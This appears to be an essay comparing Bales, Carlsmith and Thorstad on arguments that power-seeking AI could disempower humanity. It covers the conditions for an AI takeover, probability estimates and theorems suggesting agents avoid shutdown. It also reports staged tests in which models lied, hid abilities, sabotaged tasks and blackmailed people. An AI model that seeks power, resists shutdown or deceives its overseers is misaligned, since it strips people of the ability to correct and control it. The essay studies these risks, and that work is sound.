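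This route to disempowerment requires AI's abilities to fall within what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. AI must be strong enough to control us, but not so strong that it has little reason to, because it has little to gain from our labour and little to fear from our resistance. AI may pass through this zone as it gradually improves. But it's also possible that any system able to overpower humanity would already be too capable to need or fear us, in which case the zone doesn't exist. Even if it does exist, AI might control us only while passing through it and then leave us alone.

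The argument also works best if force is the most effective way for AI to get what it wants from people. Countries sometimes go to war over each other's resources, but they often do better by trading, because even the winner of a war suffers losses. An AI that attacked humans would risk retaliation, and we could use the AI systems still under our control to fight back. If several advanced systems were competing for power, we might ally with some of them against the others. Trade might therefore be the safer choice even for a purely selfish AI. Bales adds that trade can also be a way of exerting power, as critics say of China's Belt and Road Initiative. But anyone who expects economic ties with AI to disempower us would need to explain how that would happen.

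The two conditions may also interact. An AI whose abilities place it in the Goldilocks zone would still have something to fear from us, so it might find trade more attractive than force. Bales raises this possibility but doesn't think it must hold, because force is sometimes the most effective way for one group to get useful labour from another.

### Taking resources

AI could also disempower people without trying to control them. If it acquired land, money, factories and raw materials, there might not be enough left for us. Acquiring resources doesn't always deprive others, since a new mining technology, for example, can increase the supply for everyone. But an AI might steal resources when that is easier than producing them, or use up the ones that are easy to get.

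An AI might take what we need even if we were neither useful nor threatening to it, so this route doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. It does depend heavily on broadly-scoped goals, because AI systems with modest goals would need only modest resources, unless there were so many of them that their needs added up. Yudkowsky gives the extreme case, warning that an AI could have a use for the atoms in our bodies. Bales replies that nobody has established that AI's goals will be so insatiable, and that the warning also relies on other disputable assumptions.

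### The ten claims

Bales ends the takeover paper with ten claims that are important to the case for radical disempowerment. Four of them are about goals:

- Some AI systems will be goal-directed.
- Some of these will have broadly-scoped goals.
- Humans won't have enough control over the goals to make them conducive to human flourishing.
- The goals will give AI systems a reason to seek power.

Three are about whether AI systems that seek power will get it:

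- Some goal-directed systems will be much more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks.
- Goal-directed systems will outnumber humans.
- Humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power.

The last three are about the wider situation:

- There is a Goldilocks zone in which AI can control humans and still has something to gain or fear from them.
- Force will serve AI better than peaceful cooperation in using human labour and preventing human threats.
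- AI systems will seek power-to in situations where their gaining it disempowers others.

Multiplying the probabilities of these ten claims wouldn't give the risk of radical disempowerment, because disempowerment could happen even if some of the claims were false and wouldn't be certain even if all of them were true.

Recent evidence about AI agents bears mostly on the claims about goals. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes models that lied, hid their abilities, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people in simulated scenarios. Many of the most worrying examples come from staged tests in which researchers gave a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then added conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. The results lend some support to the claims that goals can motivate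 power-seeking and that developers lack full control. They provide less evidence about whether AI systems will develop broadly-scoped goals of their own, because the researchers supplied the goal and arranged the conflict.

Mazeika and colleagues found consistent rankings of outcomes in larger models, which fits the claim that some systems will be goal-directed, though a model can rank outcomes consistently without working to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Hägele and colleagues found erratic errors in long reasoning, which gives some reason to doubt that similar systems would pursue a vast goal steadily for years. These coherence experiments and the staged tests don't show whether the Goldilocks zone exists, or whether AI would do better by force than by trade.

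### Bales's own view

Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, because he is sceptical of parts of the argument that it will and expects people to act to reduce the risk. He accepts that if Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI's abilities and goals are right, the case that AI would disempower humans is relatively strong. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

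The paper concludes that the matter is unsettled, but in a footnote Bales goes further and says that, without strong evidence, we should be sceptical of extreme views about AI progress and of apocalyptic claims. He therefore treats the speculative state of the evidence as a reason to doubt that takeover will happen, not just to suspend judgement. He doesn't argue for this principle in the paper, and someone who thinks that rapid AI progress is already well supported could accept the principle and still be worried. Bales also thinks takeover is worth studying, because understanding the risk better would help people reduce it.

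Bales's definition of takeover excludes two routes to disempowerment: humans ruling through AI, and a world too complex to steer. He thinks both are also worth reflecting on. His doubts about insatiable AI don't apply to them, since neither requires an AI that seeks power for itself.

Bales does not appear to have revised this verdict since. PhilPeople lists a 2025 paper on catastrophic risk, "A polycrisis threat model for AI", published in *AI and Society*. Other recent work by Bales concerns how people should treat AI systems. The bibliography of *Artificial Persons* (2026) includes a paper by Bales against creating willing AI servants and another, with Iason Gabriel, on political disagreement about AI consciousness.

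## Comparison with Joe Carlsmith and David Thorstad

Two other philosophers have assessed much the same argument. Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a disturbing chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, has estimated the risk at less than one in a million.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), and argues that by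 2070:

1. **Possibility.** It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment Difficulty.** It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-Seeking.** Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and highly damaging ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
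5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The labels are Thorstad's. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

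In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Even if Possibility were certain, the product would be only about 8%, so an estimate above 10% requires a higher probability for at least one later premise. The argument has not changed. Thorstad takes the same six premises from a chapter Carlsmith published in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, which also includes Bales's chapter with Ngo.

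Carlsmith also worries more generally that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. Some people support this by pointing out that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other dangerous technology because a power-seeking system would work against attempts to stop it, while nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

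### Which premises Bales's doubts reach

Carlsmith says he wants to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization". An APS system has to plan and have objectives, which it can do even if its preferences are incomplete or occasionally circular. He expects such systems because he thinks goals and planning are useful. Carlsmith could therefore accept nearly everything Bales says about money pumps without changing any of his probability estimates.

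Bales's later doubts bear on the premises, although his ten claims divide the argument differently. If AI systems mostly end up with narrow goals, they will seldom have much to gain from power, which makes Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking less likely. Drexler's specialised services would weaken Incentives if they could compete with goal-directed agents. Disempowerment is less likely if AI would do better by trading with people than by forcing them, or if there is no Goldilocks zone. Thorstad also cites Bales's takeover paper as a challenge to Disempowerment.

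How much Bales weakens that premise depends on what counts as disempowerment. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report, raised this question in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He saw that extinction or imprisonment by an AI government would count, but was unsure about milder cases. Carlsmith replied that he would include futures in which humans are not persecuted but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends, especially on a cosmic scale.

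By that standard, humanity would be disempowered in Bales's example of people who keep the Earth but not the galaxy, though Bales leaves that case somewhat open. Some of the apparent disagreement about how likely disempowerment is may therefore be about how much of the universe humans need to control to avoid being disempowered.

Trade raises a similar difficulty. Garfinkel asked about a world where computer emulations of human minds have taken over the economy. Carlsmith called it an edge case if the emulations had gained all the power through voluntary, mutually beneficial trades, even though most humans wouldn't have wanted the result on reflection. So even if Bales is right that AI might prefer trade to force, people could still trade away their influence.

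### Thorstad's estimate

Open Philanthropy asked each reviewer to give a rough probability for every premise, and Carlsmith published a dozen of the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The AI researcher Nate Soares put the overall risk above 77%. Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or about one in five million.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 75% |
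| Incentives | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 0.1% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | about 5% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would become possible by 2070. Most of the gap between their overall risk estimates comes from two other premises. Carlsmith's probability is 400 times Thorstad's for Alignment Difficulty and 80 times Thorstad's for Disempowerment.

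One reader of the reviews "guffawed" at Thorstad's total and told people to practise their calibration. Another replied that extreme probabilities aren't wrong in principle, because anyone who divides their belief among millions of possibilities has to give some of them tiny probabilities.

A more serious worry is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises pushes estimates down. People may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones, or may avoid probabilities near 100%. One commenter pointed out that ten needless premises, each at 99%, would cut the final figure by about a tenth. Garfinkel's own probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. But that gap is only about fivefold, while Carlsmith's estimate is more than 200,000 times Thorstad's.

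### From useful power to catastrophic power

In the review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. He develops the complaint in the 2026 paper, where he separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
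- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money and influence, few would commit a serious crime for them, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Showing that power is useful to AI therefore establishes only Goal Realization, but Carlsmith's argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

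Thorstad notes that many writers move from the claim that power is useful to the claim that AI systems will pursue it by assuming that these systems optimise goals roughly as an EU maximiser does. He cites Bales's paper on exploitation as a reason to doubt this assumption. His own objection doesn't depend on that doubt, because it would apply even to a system with perfectly coherent preferences, as long as the system valued things besides power.

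Bales and Thorstad both ask how far a system would go to achieve its goals, but Bales looks at how large those goals are, while Thorstad looks at what else the system values. A system with a large goal, such as making as much money as possible over the next thousand years, might still refuse to take control of anyone if it cared more about human freedom. And a system with a small goal might harm people for a slight advantage if it didn't care about them at all.

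Thorstad thinks there is some evidence that AI systems will care about the right things. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, which refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad concludes that a capable system needn't understand its instructions so crudely.

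This counts against Russell's example, in which the system takes its instructions too literally. But a model that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it. The models that blackmailed people in staged tests could presumably have explained what is wrong with blackmail. Thorstad accepts in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that moral understanding and moral motivation are different, but says that anyone who expects advanced AI to lack the motivation has to argue for that claim.

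### Theorems about most reward functions

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's power in a state s is:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

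Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can get from s if it acts optimally, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because power concerns the future. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small example shows why more options mean more power. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so a patient agent enters the room in most cases.

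Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the futures open to the agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice, which leaves more options, as favour the second. They infer that most agents would avoid being shut down, and conjecture that these agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

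Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its actual rewards, while the theorem is about what would happen if those rewards were shuffled. The theorem therefore predicts the behaviour of trained systems only if training could easily have produced the shuffled values instead. In his example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives an agent who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that agent. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Developers likewise don't pick reward functions at random, and they also choose the training data.

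The theorem's result also depends on how the modeller counts states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this is right, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The alternative, with which Thorstad has some sympathy, is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. But in that case, counting states is a bad guide to whether an agent will enter Dreamland, and so also to whether it will avoid shutdown.

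Thorstad finds a similar gap in an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that an agent maximises the sum of its utilities across them. Such an agent will strip resources from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. For example, if the condition of one region can change the agent's utility by at most 6, the agent will strip that region to gain 10 somewhere else. Thorstad replies that the model takes the weight of each region as given, and that designers could give the human region a large weight, in which case resources would flow towards people. This is easy in the model, but Carlsmith expects it to be difficult to give human interests the right weight in a trained system. Thorstad's reply therefore shows that the theorem doesn't establish the danger, but doesn't rule it out.

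These criticisms fit well with Bales's objection to unconstrained utility functions and with the survey's focus on the goals AI systems will actually have. Thorstad uses Gallow's work mainly to show that little follows without substantive assumptions about AI. This applies to reassuring conclusions as well as alarming ones.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds his own formal framework and reaches a conclusion between the two camps. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction.

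Carlsmith can drop the theorems and still keep Alignment Difficulty. As Garfinkel summarises the report, its case for that premise is partly about training and resembles Ngo and Bales's account of how training can produce misaligned goals. Carlsmith also needs the claim that systems with the wrong objectives will usually want power, which Garfinkel found the least convincing part of the report. He thought it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't seek power.

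### How fast capability might grow

Thorstad (2024) also argues, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that defenders of the hypothesis haven't adequately supported their assumptions about growth. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Riley Harris, in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the idea as a loop in which each improvement makes a system better at improving itself.

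Those assumptions matter because a loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. If every round makes a system 10% more capable, it will be more than 100 times as capable after 50 rounds. But if the first round adds 10% and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the system will never gain more than 20% in total. Defenders of the hypothesis often appeal to the proportionality thesis, roughly the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

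Bales and his co-authors discuss this dispute in their 2024 survey. Like Thorstad, they want more evidence, but they find the proportionality thesis less outlandish than it may seem, and neither side fully convinces them. *Rebooting the singularity* later defended the hypothesis against philosophical critics with philosophical and empirical arguments. It defines the singularity more weakly, as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Someone could accept this and still agree with Thorstad that AI won't quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

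Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a singularity in either sense. He puts less emphasis than some writers on very rapid progress, self-improvement or a single system that takes over the world. Speed could still affect Disempowerment, since slower progress would give people more time to notice failures and correct them. For Bales, fast progress would have mixed effects, because AI would spend less time in the Goldilocks zone but people would have less time to respond.

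### Burden of proof

Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs an equally strong argument, especially when governments base policy on it. Carlsmith has some sympathy for people who distrust forecasts about events decades away, but he thinks we can do better than refusing to guess, since our actions are often bets about the future anyway. The 2024 survey presents its arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof. In the takeover paper, Bales's scepticism about apocalyptic claims is closer to Thorstad's position.

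Thorstad's standard is reasonable for deciding whether someone has established a conclusion, but it can't by itself justify a probability of 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty, because a claim can be fairly likely even if every published argument for it has a gap. A figure that low requires positive evidence that alignment will be manageable. Thorstad points to language models' moral understanding and expects broad training to make dangerous mistakes rarer, which gives some grounds for optimism but doesn't justify 99.9% confidence.

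Bales gives no probability of takeover in the exploitation paper, the takeover paper or the joint survey. His scepticism doesn't imply one either, since even Carlsmith's original 5% estimate meant that catastrophe was unlikely.
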